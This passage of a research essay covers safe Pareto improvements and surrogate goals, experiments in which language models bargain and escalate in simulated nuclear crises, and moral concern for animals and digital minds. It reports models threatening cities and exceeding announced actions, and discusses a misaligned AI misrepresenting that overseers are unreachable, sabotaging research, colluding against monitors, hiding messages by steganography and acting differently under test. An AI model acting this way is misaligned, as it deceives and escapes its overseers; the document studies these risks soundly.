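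In the solution, each assistant names a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of one. The first names slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either employer. The second does the same with slot 2. The best outcome in both sets is slot 3, so the employers get 1 each instead of 0. The first assistant loses nothing by naming the larger set, because no outcome in it gives the other employer more than the 1 it would get if its assistant surrendered and accepted slot 1. Each set must depend on the other side's program, since an assistant that always offered slot 3 might end up there against a rival that would have accepted something better for the assistant's own employer.

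DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent is at least as well off in expectation with a program of this kind as without one. When all the agents use such programs, none does worse than in its least preferred efficient outcome, which is the guarantee mentioned earlier. They also prove that, in general, no stronger guarantee follows from this argument.

The guarantee's value depends on how bad the conflict would be. When two sides divide a stake of 100, the worst efficient outcome for either is to get 0. If a war would be worth 30 to each, a guarantee of at least 0 doesn't help. If a war would leave each side at −50, because of threats carried out or destruction beyond the stake itself, the guarantee raises both to at least 0. The theorem therefore protects against conflicts worse than total surrender, which are the ones that worry people who work on s-risks.

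The proof makes strong assumptions. The agents submit their programs independently and can read one another's code exactly. When two programs promise an agent the same payoff, the agent picks the one that renegotiates. Each agent is also certain that the others will not punish it for being willing to fall back. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this last belief is reasonable, because punishing a willing partner brings no benefit and, in some versions, forfeits the fallback. But DiGiovanni's agenda lists three weaknesses:

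- A rival may not look at the details of a program. It may notice only that an agent uses SPIs at all, take this as a sign of softness and demand more.
- The published algorithm offers its fallback to any partner that uses the same general type of program, so a partner risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks that a conditional offer would repair this but has not yet confirmed it formally.
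- Agents must be able to verify what a rival would have done in situations that never arose, which the opacity of today's models prevents.

He also reports unpublished work in which the main argument seems to hold when one side commits before the other, though he has not yet checked this precisely. A July 2026 revision of an online summary of the paper softened some strong statements about how plausible the assumptions are.

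### Two objections to the framework

Oesterheld himself has pointed out a gap in the justification for SPIs. His paper with Conitzer compares the SPI with one default, in which the representatives play the original game, but the players have other options. Suppose a company expects a payoff of 50 from the default and 60 from the SPI, but 70 if it instructs its representative to treat any concession as a disaster. The theorem shows that both companies do better under the SPI than under the default, but it does not cover that instruction. If both companies chose it, they might do worse than under the default.

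One way to close the gap is to find a transformation that improves on any programs the agents might have chosen, so that no default has special status. DiGiovanni and colleagues attempt this, which is why the assumptions in their proof matter so much. Oesterheld suggests that an agent adopt its surrogate goal before deciding on other commitments. In the example of the digits of pi, the successor minds the harmless threat as much as A minded the original one, so it has the same reason to be cautious when it sets its demands. If A set the demands beforehand, knowing that it would soon be safe from real threats, it would have less reason to be cautious.

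The researcher Vojtech Kovarik objects that the whole framing is unrealistic. The formal models assume that each side already has a representative and a default way of playing before anyone thinks of an SPI, but real people and companies would know about SPIs while choosing their representatives. In a story from the debate over this objection, armed bandits rob a caravan, and the travellers promise to treat toy guns as if they were real. The bandits switch to toy guns, but since nobody gets shot, the travellers now have a reason to become people who resist. If the bandits foresee this, they keep their real guns. If each side believes it is committing first, the travellers resist and the bandits shoot them.

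Oesterheld replies that this depends on how people choose representatives. Someone who hires a lawyer for a single dispute, and knows how aggressive each candidate is, might pick a tougher one because an SPI limits the damage. But people often use the lawyer they already have, and it is hard to tell in advance how tough a lawyer will be. He concedes that his paper with Conitzer says little about the question. His reply seems weaker for AI, because developers design their systems and can test how they negotiate. Oesterheld has also said it would be a problem if he spent twenty years making decisions differently, for instance about how to train his AI, because he knew that surrogate goals would protect him later. DiGiovanni's foreknowledge independence partly aims to turn these worries into a condition that developers could check.

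### How early decisions could rule SPIs out

If SPIs leave everyone better off, advanced AI systems might adopt them without help, and DiGiovanni thinks they probably will. He still wants to work on SPIs because the conflicts they could prevent are so large and because humans or early AI systems might remove the option by mistake (he calls this "lock-out"). Even without lock-out, the systems might adopt SPIs only after a conflict has begun.

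In the simplest case, an AI becomes unable to carry out an SPI. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and thinks it would add very little risk. That seems right if the AI applies the exception honestly. A misaligned AI could claim its overseers were out of reach or describe some other change as a surrogate goal, so developers would have to word the exception narrowly and test it.

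Early decisions could also leave an AI able to carry out an SPI but give its rivals reasons to refuse it. If Oesterheld is right that a surrogate goal must come before other bargaining commitments, a system that has already committed to its demands has missed its chance to adopt one. Rivals may suspect that it set those demands high because it expected protection. If SPIs are harder to agree on when one side moves first, a system could also lose its chance by committing too late. A general rule against hasty commitments would therefore prevent some systems from losing the chance to use an SPI, but it could also delay the commitments that make one possible.

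### From theory to AI companies

The Center's 2026 agenda has three strands. In the first, researchers test whether current models make clear mistakes about SPIs. A model might endorse an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, fail to suggest an SPI where one is plainly advisable, misunderstand the definition, or refuse an SPI because it is confused about the other side's incentives. The tests start as conversations, and the researchers plan to move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. They also want to find out whether simple measures help, such as giving the model reading material on SPIs.

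According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center has posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes a workflow for more such tests and gives his rough sense of what counts as an unambiguous failure. He warns that such failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that today's models may reveal little about future ones. The tests check whether a model reasons well about SPIs, which is a much more modest question than whether an SPI would restrain two powerful systems in a real dispute.

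The second strand combines the theoretical questions above with a case to put to AI companies. DiGiovanni wants to reach the technical staff who decide how to train and deploy models. He plans to show them examples of frontier models reasoning badly about SPIs, and historical precedents such as single combat and "counting coup", in which Native American warriors on the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy without killing him. He would ask only for measures that take little effort, such as including good material on SPIs in the training data or keeping a checklist of decisions that could cause lock-out. At the Center's February 2026 workshop on its proposals for companies, outside participants urged it to clarify its concepts further and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour, and the Center rewrote its plans accordingly.

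The third strand is preparing for AI systems to do some of the research. In April, DiGiovanni's impression was that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they could help with certain tasks. The Center is building a benchmark, which it plans to keep private by default, to track which tasks it can give to AI. These tasks include spotting where a document confuses two notions of what an agent would have done without an SPI, and finding known errors in proofs. A misaligned model might sabotage the research, but DiGiovanni worries less about this here because SPIs would benefit a misaligned AI too.

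The Center says its "very limited capacity" on this agenda has held back progress. It ran a four-week online course in August 2026, partly to find people to hire. Its plans for 2027 may change. The Center intends to keep asking experts for feedback and says it would not be surprised if its priorities shifted.

No AI developer has publicly said that it has given a system a surrogate goal, built in a renegotiation program or changed a training policy to keep SPIs possible. The proposals don't require much from a company, but they bring it little benefit for now, because a surrogate goal deflects threats only if rivals can verify it, and a renegotiation program does nothing until another system has one.

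## What experiments with AI agents show about conflict and cooperation

Theories of AI conflict mostly describe ideal agents that reason well and can make binding promises. To see how real systems behave, researchers give language models a dispute and record what they do. This work belongs to cooperative AI, a young field that studies how AI systems with different goals can reach results that benefit all of them. Several people who work on safe Pareto improvements are active in the field, including Oesterheld, Conitzer and Clifton. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* also supports studying groups of agents because long exchanges may draw them into situations very unlike their safety training.

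*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together, as when two self-driving cars trying to avoid a crash swerve to the same side. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete. The paper notes that aligning each AI with its owner does not prevent conflict, because the owners may want incompatible things.

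### Bargaining over a contract

Language models usually reach a deal when they have something to trade. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 games in which a buyer and a seller negotiate an order's size and payment. Only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is, which is the kind of private information that Fearon blames for some wars. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of games. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational players, and because of the delay they lost between 21% and 34% of the value that an ideal deal would have created.

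The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of games, while the strongest never did. When OpenAI's models played each other, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average, compared with 50% for Google's models and 70% for Alibaba's. The patience that the researchers wrote into each agent's instructions had the largest effect on the split, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain.

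The high rate of agreement is only mildly reassuring about conflict, because neither side could hurt the other except by holding out. It also does not mean that the agents bargained well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their partners wanted. The agents understood this information early on but did not reliably get better deals from it, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring agents to say what they wanted in return for each concession made their moves look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient. Proposals in which AI systems read each other's code could have the same problem, since an agent may understand its rival and still miss a deal that would help both.

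People can change how well an AI agent negotiates by changing its instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote and refined prompts for agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Warmth, dominance and planning all affected the agents' performance, as they do when humans negotiate.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Conflict is much more common when the agents have weapons and a contest to win. In Project Kahn, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between two invented nuclear powers, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

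Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a simulated accident escalated to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

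Some of this behaviour resembles the threats that worry people who work on s-risks. Gemini threatened to launch missiles at its opponent's population centres unless the opponent gave way. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced.

Deadlines seemed to greatly change how GPT-5.2 played. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games. With one, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario's story.

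A much larger study found more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with real countries as the decision-makers. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. Threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

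The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counted games and Jensen's team counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices in each. If every choice carried an independent 1% chance of nuclear use, about 27% of games would include it, still far below the 95% in Payne's study. Payne's models were also trying to win a contest against an escalating opponent, whereas Jensen's team asked for a single recommendation with nothing to win.

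In the larger study, too, answers matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences in the answers may be appropriate.

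A test that offers only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" can also make a model look more hostile than it is. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 of those answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention ethics or civilians. In one version, the country was certain to win without a strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

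Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet the English version with an added instruction about which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The 93% rate is far above the original 40%, so adding the instruction had a large effect in itself. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched almost every time in every language.

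All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers in Jensen's study, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% or 100% of its games in Payne's, depending on the deadline, and launched in at least 93% of its runs in Touchent's. The studies measured different things, but together they show that no single rate describes how willing a model is to use nuclear weapons.

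Earlier models also behaved unpredictably. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all escalated at first. Most of the models took violent and nuclear actions, though rarely. Newer models reason at greater length about what their opponents believe, but Payne's results suggest that this does not make them more willing to compromise.

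### Why agents attack, and what stops them

Simpler games make it easier to see which features of a dispute lead to conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play a game in which each agent repeatedly chooses whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The instructions rank attacking a peaceful rival as the best outcome, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and then being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time and ran 80 games of each version.

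| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three agents instead of two | 81.3% |
| Agents know that there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Agents can send each other public messages | 42.5% |

Most wars in the basic version began in the first period. Knowing when the game will end makes war more likely because an agent expects an attack in the last period, so it has a reason to attack in the one before, and so on back to the start. Messages reduced war even though the agents were free to break their word. Most of the remaining wars were attacks by one side, as one would expect if some agents broke their promises or attacked a partner who trusted them.

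An agent that attacked in this game was following the ranking it had been given, so the result is poor evidence of spite. The game also makes peace unusually hard to keep, because the first attack ends the game before the victim can retaliate, and the agents are not told how much a longer peace is worth.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents, using six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In its version of the dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and all except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time.

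The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Remedy | How it works | Gain with all models equally common | Gain after users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 7% | 2% |
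| Repetition | The same players keep meeting and remember recent rounds | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but each player sees the other's record | 32% | not measured |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a public plan choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

A contract might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2 points. A lone defector then gets 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. A mediator might cooperate on behalf of both players if both use it, and defect on behalf of the one who uses it if the other doesn't. A player who uses it cannot be exploited, and two who use it get 2 points each.

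Contracts and mediators worked best, but the experimenters' software enforced the payments and carried out the mediator's plan. Two AI systems fighting over a country may have nobody to do this, which is the problem Powell describes. Repeated play needs no enforcer, but it helped much less when the partners kept changing, even though each could see the other's record. Showing players a longer record, including how their partners' past partners had behaved, lowered the gain from 32% to 23%.

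The last column is relevant to the worry that competition will make AI systems spiteful. Users' switching to better-scoring models pushed out the more cooperative ones when there was no remedy, but favored them when there was repetition, mediation or contracts. This is encouraging, but the simulation only changed how common each model was. It did not retrain the models, so it cannot show how competitive training would affect their goals.

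Other researchers have tried to make models cooperate by telling them to adopt a prosocial persona or by fine-tuning them on moral decisions. Tewolde and colleagues object that these methods depend on developers and users choosing to apply them. Training language models against many different partners might make their cooperation more robust, but this study varied the partners only during testing. Hammond and colleagues list evaluating models against varied partners as a direction for future research.

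### When cooperation is the danger

A score that counts only the players' gains can reward them for harming everyone else. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are software agents that set prices for rival shops. They cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. The contract that fines a defector 2 points then enforces a cartel, and customers pay higher prices. Hammond and colleagues list markets as one setting for collusion. They note that collusion can also arise through steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking content.

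Collusion could also defeat safety measures. Some plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another's work and report misbehaviour, which fails if the two collude. An AI disposed to cooperate with other AIs in general might be a worse inspector.

Cooperation between AI systems does not protect anyone who has no say in their agreements. Two systems that both rely on suffering digital workers could settle every dispute peacefully and go on using them. Work on AI conflict therefore does little to reduce incidental s-risks unless at least one of the parties cares about the victims.

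### How far the results carry over to powerful AI

In most of these experiments, the agents could lose only points. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and suggests that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Anthropic's Project Deal, which Liang and Xu describe, had the most realistic stakes. In it, Claude agents traded employees' real belongings, and more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. But these were small purchases among colleagues, with far less at stake than in a struggle for control of the future.

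Models may also behave differently because they can tell they are being tested. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly. The launch rates therefore show what the models do when told they are playing a game. A model that recognises a test might be more careful than in real use, to look safe, or less careful, because no lives are at stake. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the same model's choices when it believes the situation is real and when it does not.

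The agents' sensitivity to instructions shows that developers can influence how agents bargain, so the outcome is contingent in DiGiovanni's sense. But if one sentence in a prompt can change their behavior, another can probably reverse the change, so it is unlikely to persist. A future system with settled goals might be much harder to sway. We cannot tell from today's experiments whether such a system would settle on the restraint of Jensen's advisers or the aggression of Payne's leaders.

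For these reasons, comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the absolute rates. Chupilkin's four models differed greatly in how often they attacked, but the effects of adding a third agent, a known end point or messages appeared within each model. These effects also match what game theory predicts for any agent that pursues its own payoff, which gives some reason to expect them in more capable systems. Game theory gives no such reason to expect the 95% rate of nuclear use in Payne's games.

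The experiments provide the least evidence about the disputes that matter most for s-risks. Agents in Payne's and Chupilkin's games are not bound by what they announce, so the games cannot show how models would behave in a race to make irrevocable commitments. DiGiovanni may eventually run the Center's tests of reasoning about SPIs in Project Kahn and in Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players must weigh conquest against their citizens' welfare.

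## Extending moral concern to animals and digital minds

Peace between AI systems does not protect beings that none of them cares about, so some longtermists try to widen the *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests people and institutions take into account. The historian William Lecky wrote in 1869 that this circle had grown over the centuries, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image in 1981.

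Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, say that a community's circle has expanded when it gives more moral consideration to beings it used to give less than full consideration. The definition is neutral, so people can agree that a circle has grown and still regret it. Ideally, Anthis and Paez want the circle to include all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. They argue that anyone deciding how to act should consider everyone the action could benefit or harm, and that most people currently ignore many such beings. Their argument leaves open whether some beings matter more than others.

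About 8 billion humans share the planet with more than 100 billion domestic animals, mostly chickens and fish. Browning and Veit (2022), in *Longtermism and Animals*, argue that longtermists have mainly considered future humans, although there will probably be a great many future animals, and they are likely to suffer. Digital minds could be even more numerous and harder to sympathise with. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, gives the example of a sophisticated asteroid-mining program that can feel but has no face or other familiar sign of it.

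### How advocacy is supposed to help

The strategy depends on three steps:

1. Advocates persuade more people to care about animals or digital minds.
2. Those people change laws and business practices, and the values that developers train into AI.
3. The changes last long enough to affect beings in the far future.

Each step can fail. Baumann notes in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* that campaigners may provoke opponents who spread the opposite view. People with better values may also choose harmful actions. For instance, many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, although wild animals suffer greatly from hunger and disease. Finally, competition or an uncontrolled AI might prevent human values from influencing the future.

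Even without such a catastrophe, a change in attitudes may fade. If half of it disappeared every 25 years, about 6% would remain after a century. Baumann replies that the change could also grow, because people who are persuaded may become advocates. If every ten supporters were succeeded by eleven recruits every 25 years, their number would rise by almost half over a century. He thinks it is unclear which is more likely.

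Advocates could also bring forward a change that would have happened anyway. Suppose society would protect digital minds properly by 2100, and a campaign achieves this by 2090. The campaign prevents ten years of mistreatment, but it affects later centuries only if some event fixes society's values during that decade. If the chance of this is 5%, the campaign has a 5% chance of changing the far future. Anthis and Paez therefore care more about influencing the direction of moral change than its speed, though they accept that speed matters if an AI may soon lock in whatever values people hold.

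Baumann argues that new supporters could have lasting effects during their own lives, even if public attitudes later returned to where they began, because some of them might help to design AI or write its regulations. On this account, advocates do not need to convert society as a whole. Baumann points out that a fairly low level of concern for animals has already led to welfare laws and stunning before slaughter, which prevent a large part of the suffering that would otherwise occur. If future technology lets people be kind with little sacrifice, a small minority that cares might achieve most of what a majority could.

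But a little concern does a lot of good only if people apply it consistently. Most people care about dogs and cats but do nothing for farm animals. A society could similarly protect friendly humanlike robots while ignoring the software that runs its factories.

### What people say and what they do

The second step has the worst record of the three. Anthis and Paez distinguish the moral circle people say they hold from the one their choices imply. In a 2017 survey, around 87% of US adults agreed that farmed animals have roughly the same ability as humans to feel pain and discomfort. Yet around 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian stayed at 5–6% from 1999 to 2018.

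Diet can understate people's concern for animals, since someone may eat meat and still vote for better treatment of them. Anthis and Paez place voting between answering a survey and changing one's behaviour, because it expresses an attitude but has real consequences. Even so, if most people already believe that farm animals suffer as humans do, campaigners have to do more than convince the rest. They also have to get people to act on the belief, or make it easy to do so, for example by developing meat grown from cells.

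People also extend moral concern unevenly. Anthis and Paez describe a 2016 study that measured this concern on a scale that predicts who will make sacrifices to help others. Family and friends ranked highest, followed by people's own group, revered figures, stigmatised people and outsiders. Animals thought to be highly sentient ranked below all of these. Animals thought to be less sentient ranked below the natural environment and above only plants and villains. These results give little reason to expect much sympathy for a digital mind without a body or face.

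Attitudes to digital minds are less settled. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* concludes from surveys that people's judgements will depend on many factors and that consensus is unlikely. Early arguments could therefore have a large influence on people's views. But survey answers may be a poor guide to what people will accept once protecting digital minds requires sacrifices. The Sentience Institute's national survey on AI sentience has the same limitation, since respondents give up nothing by expressing sympathy for an AI.

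Advocates also have little research on how to persuade people. Anthis complained in 2018 that, despite centuries of advocacy, very little good research had critically examined what works. He also saw this as an opportunity, because careful newcomers could easily do better than the average campaigner. He may be right about publishing books or winning welfare reforms from companies. But it is much harder to learn which arguments still influence people decades later, and the longtermist case for advocacy depends on that.

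### Does concern for one group spread to others?

Few advocates can campaign directly for beings that do not exist yet. Anthis and Paez suggest starting with neglected beings that already exist. They think concern for farmed animals in particular may be a "gateway" to concern for very different minds in the future. This depends on moral concern spreading from one group to another.

Anthis and Paez begin their historical evidence with the campaign against slavery. William Wilberforce in Britain and George Thorndike Angell in the United States were prominent opponents of slavery who also helped found early societies against animal cruelty. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill supported abolition, equality between men and women, and moral consideration for animals. Anthis and Paez also argue that morality made a difference independently of economics, since the transatlantic slave trade was highly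 profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed Britain's part in it in 1807.

These cases support the first step better than they support spillover. They are good evidence that a moral movement can defeat a profitable industry. But Wilberforce may have opposed both slavery and cruelty to animals because he was compassionate, not because his work against slavery led him to care about animals. Anthis and Paez accept that rising wealth or new technology might explain much of the moral change of recent centuries. Baumann expects influence in both directions, because technology changes what people value and people who care about animals speed up the development of alternatives to meat.

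The psychological evidence has a similar weakness. People who draw a sharp line between humans and animals tend to be more prejudiced against other races, and both attitudes are linked to social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups. If this preference causes both attitudes, persuading someone to care about pigs may not change their view of immigrants or software. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* concedes that it is unclear whether concern for animals transfers to artificial beings. If artificial beings will eventually be the most numerous, campaigning directly for their rights may be more effective. The paper suggests promoting concern for all sentient beings together and adjusting the approach as evidence about artificial sentience emerges.

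Scientists have changed their minds about animal consciousness. When the zoologist Donald Griffin wrote about animal awareness in 1981, many colleagues dismissed him, even though he was famous for discovering how bats navigate by echo. In 2012, a group of prominent neuroscientists declared that humans are not the only animals with the brain structures that generate consciousness.

### Why factory farming grew anyway

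The number of land animals killed for meat each year has risen about sevenfold since 1970, even as attitudes toward animals improved, which suggests that concern does not reliably spread and lead to action. Vinding notes in *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes* that writers such as Gompertz and Moore made strong arguments against exploiting and killing animals in the nineteenth century, yet people did both on a far greater scale in the twentieth than ever before. Anthis and Paez conclude that in some societies the range of beings people say they care about seems to be growing, but the range their choices show concern for has clearly narrowed if we include animals on factory farms.

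Without the advocates, there might have been fewer welfare laws and even more animals in cages. But a new technology can increase suffering much faster than advocates can increase concern. Baumann makes the same point about the future in his 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*. According to Rozas's 2023 review, he fears that people will become able to create artificial sentient beings cheaply and profitably before they have learned to care about them.

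Anthis expects factory farming to disappear eventually because animals are an inefficient way to produce meat, and he worries more about similar but more efficient systems. An employer of digital workers might find that punishment motivates them better than reward, and powerful people may enjoy having power over beings that can feel. The farm analogy is therefore useful mainly as a warning about how people treat beings that are profitable and unable to object.

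The idea that moral circles always grow is also doubtful. Anthis and Paez point out that some societies now care less about dead ancestors and supernatural beings than they once did. They also note that some ancient Roman philosophers included all animals in discussions of natural rights, while later philosophers included only humans. A commenter on the essay *Future-proof ethics* suggests that the steady widening is partly an illusion, because we do not count the loss of concern for ghosts or sacred animals as narrowing when we no longer think they matter.

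Optimists can reply that future people will have more time to reflect and will come to care about all sentient beings. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects the argument that moral progress so far gives good reason to expect people to converge on promoting what is really good. It doubts that they will converge even under reasonably good conditions.

### Whose values would shape AI

AI could make the third step much easier, because a system with settled goals might preserve the values people held when they built it. Anthis and Paez therefore think it is particularly important that people making decisions about artificial general intelligence consider every sentient being. Baumann similarly suggests combining advocacy with work on technology by "shaping the values of the people who shape technology". A campaign aimed at a few thousand engineers and executives could be much cheaper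 than one aimed at the public.

How much these people's values matter depends on how they build the system. If developers choose an AI's values directly, their own moral circle could be decisive. If they train it to do what customers want, the customers' attitudes matter more. Some alignment researchers have proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Anthis agrees with Tomasik that current moral views would probably still matter under this approach. Advocacy would not affect an AI that ends up with an arbitrary goal through a programming error.

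Language models complicate this further because they learn from human writing, in which people express sympathy for animals and also explain how to raise them cheaply. A model could give a thoughtful answer about the suffering of hens and then ignore that suffering when asked to reduce an egg producer's costs. In the experiments on conflict, adding one sentence could change a model's choices considerably. To find out whether a model's goals include concern for animals, a developer would therefore have to test the model on practical tasks that do not mention ethics, and repeat the tests after further training.

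Legal change is a slower route. Anthis and Paez suggest campaigning for the legal personhood of animals. This might benefit only a few animals at first, but the law might later extend the same status to artificial beings. However, a court could recognise an animal as a legal person because it is a living creature, and this reasoning would exclude software. Anthis and Paez also want public and private institutions to mention a wider range of beings in their charters and constitutions, which are harder to change than ordinary policies.

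### Moral advocacy or alignment?

Most longtermists would choose to work on alignment rather than on extending moral concern. Anthis (2018), in *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, tentatively disagrees. He thinks the expected value of the far future is close to zero, because a significant chance of a very bad future offsets the chance of a good one. If so, ensuring that humanity survives is worth less than improving how it treats other beings.

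Like MacAskill, 80,000 Hours had argued for keeping humanity alive so that later generations can work out what is right. Anthis replies that this argument assumes the optimism it is meant to justify, because it relies on those generations doing the research, acting well on the results and having the power to do so. Survival keeps terrible options open as well as good ones.

He also thinks moral advocacy could affect more scenarios, such as those where AI develops slowly and is easy to control, or where a country with little interest in alignment builds it first. Self-interest will draw people to alignment anyway, but hens and digital workers cannot pay anyone to represent them.

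His evidence that this work is neglected is less persuasive. In 2018 he knew of only one organisation in effective altruism explicitly committed to widening moral concern, which he had co-founded. But he also considered the work of the leading farm animal charities relevant, and they had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, while alignment work received an estimated $6.6 million. Counting those charities, the two fields were about equally funded, though alignment budgets seemed to be growing faster.

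Anthis accepts that technical research is probably easier than changing society, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. An alignment solution might also need no further defence once found, whereas later generations could reverse a moral change. He answers that AI may well lock in values, which would make moral progress permanent too. But a campaign that takes decades to change public opinion will finish too late if lock-in comes soon, and opinion has more time to revert if lock-in comes much later.

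Baumann describes his views as mostly intuitions, and the comparison depends heavily on them. For someone who expects lock-in within a few years, persuading AI developers looks better than persuading the public, and the choice between advocacy and alignment work becomes less stark. Baumann tentatively favors influencing technology directly when someone can find a safe and practical way to do it, and is otherwise agnostic.

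### When wider concern creates more suffering

People who care about a group of beings may want there to be more of them. Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* discusses Tomasik's warning that concern for digital minds might lead people to create as many happy ones as possible, and so increase the number that suffer. Some classical utilitarians already defend breeding animals for food if the animals' lives contain more happiness than suffering.

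Suppose an uncaring civilisation creates a million digital minds, half of which suffer, while a caring one creates a billion, of which 1% suffer. The caring civilisation has 10 million suffering minds and the uncaring one has 500,000. A classical utilitarian may still prefer the caring civilisation because of its 990 million happy minds, but someone who puts suffering first will not.

The comparison reverses if the uncaring civilisation also creates a billion minds because they are useful workers. It would then have 500 million suffering minds, fifty times as many as the caring one. The objection is therefore weaker when people create minds for profit than when they create them for the minds' own sake. The history of farming suggests that profit will be a powerful motive.

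Vinding also shows that requiring an enormous amount of happiness in return for any suffering does not solve the problem. In a future with 10³⁰ beings that each live for a century, a rule that permits one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness would allow more than 10²⁸ years of such suffering. If the rule required 10¹⁵ times as much happiness, it would still allow more than 10 trillion years.

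His response is to widen the moral circle and deepen concern for suffering at the same time, since people who care intensely about suffering may otherwise ignore most of the beings that experience it. He still expects widening the circle on its own to do more good than harm. Rozas is more confident. He finds it much less plausible that widening the circle backfires than that it helps, though he does not estimate how likely either is. DiGiovanni suggests promoting a norm against actions that risk immense suffering. This would address Vinding's worry more directly, because it would limit how many minds people create as well as how they treat them.

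### Opposition and competition between values

Advocates may also strengthen their opponents. Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, warns that highly controversial campaigns could cause a permanent backlash, and that severe conflict involving altruistic movements could itself lead to an s-risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering therefore advises animal advocates to prioritize eventual success over quick success, to avoid association with other divisive political causes, and to argue against species discrimination in general rather than for veganism in particular.

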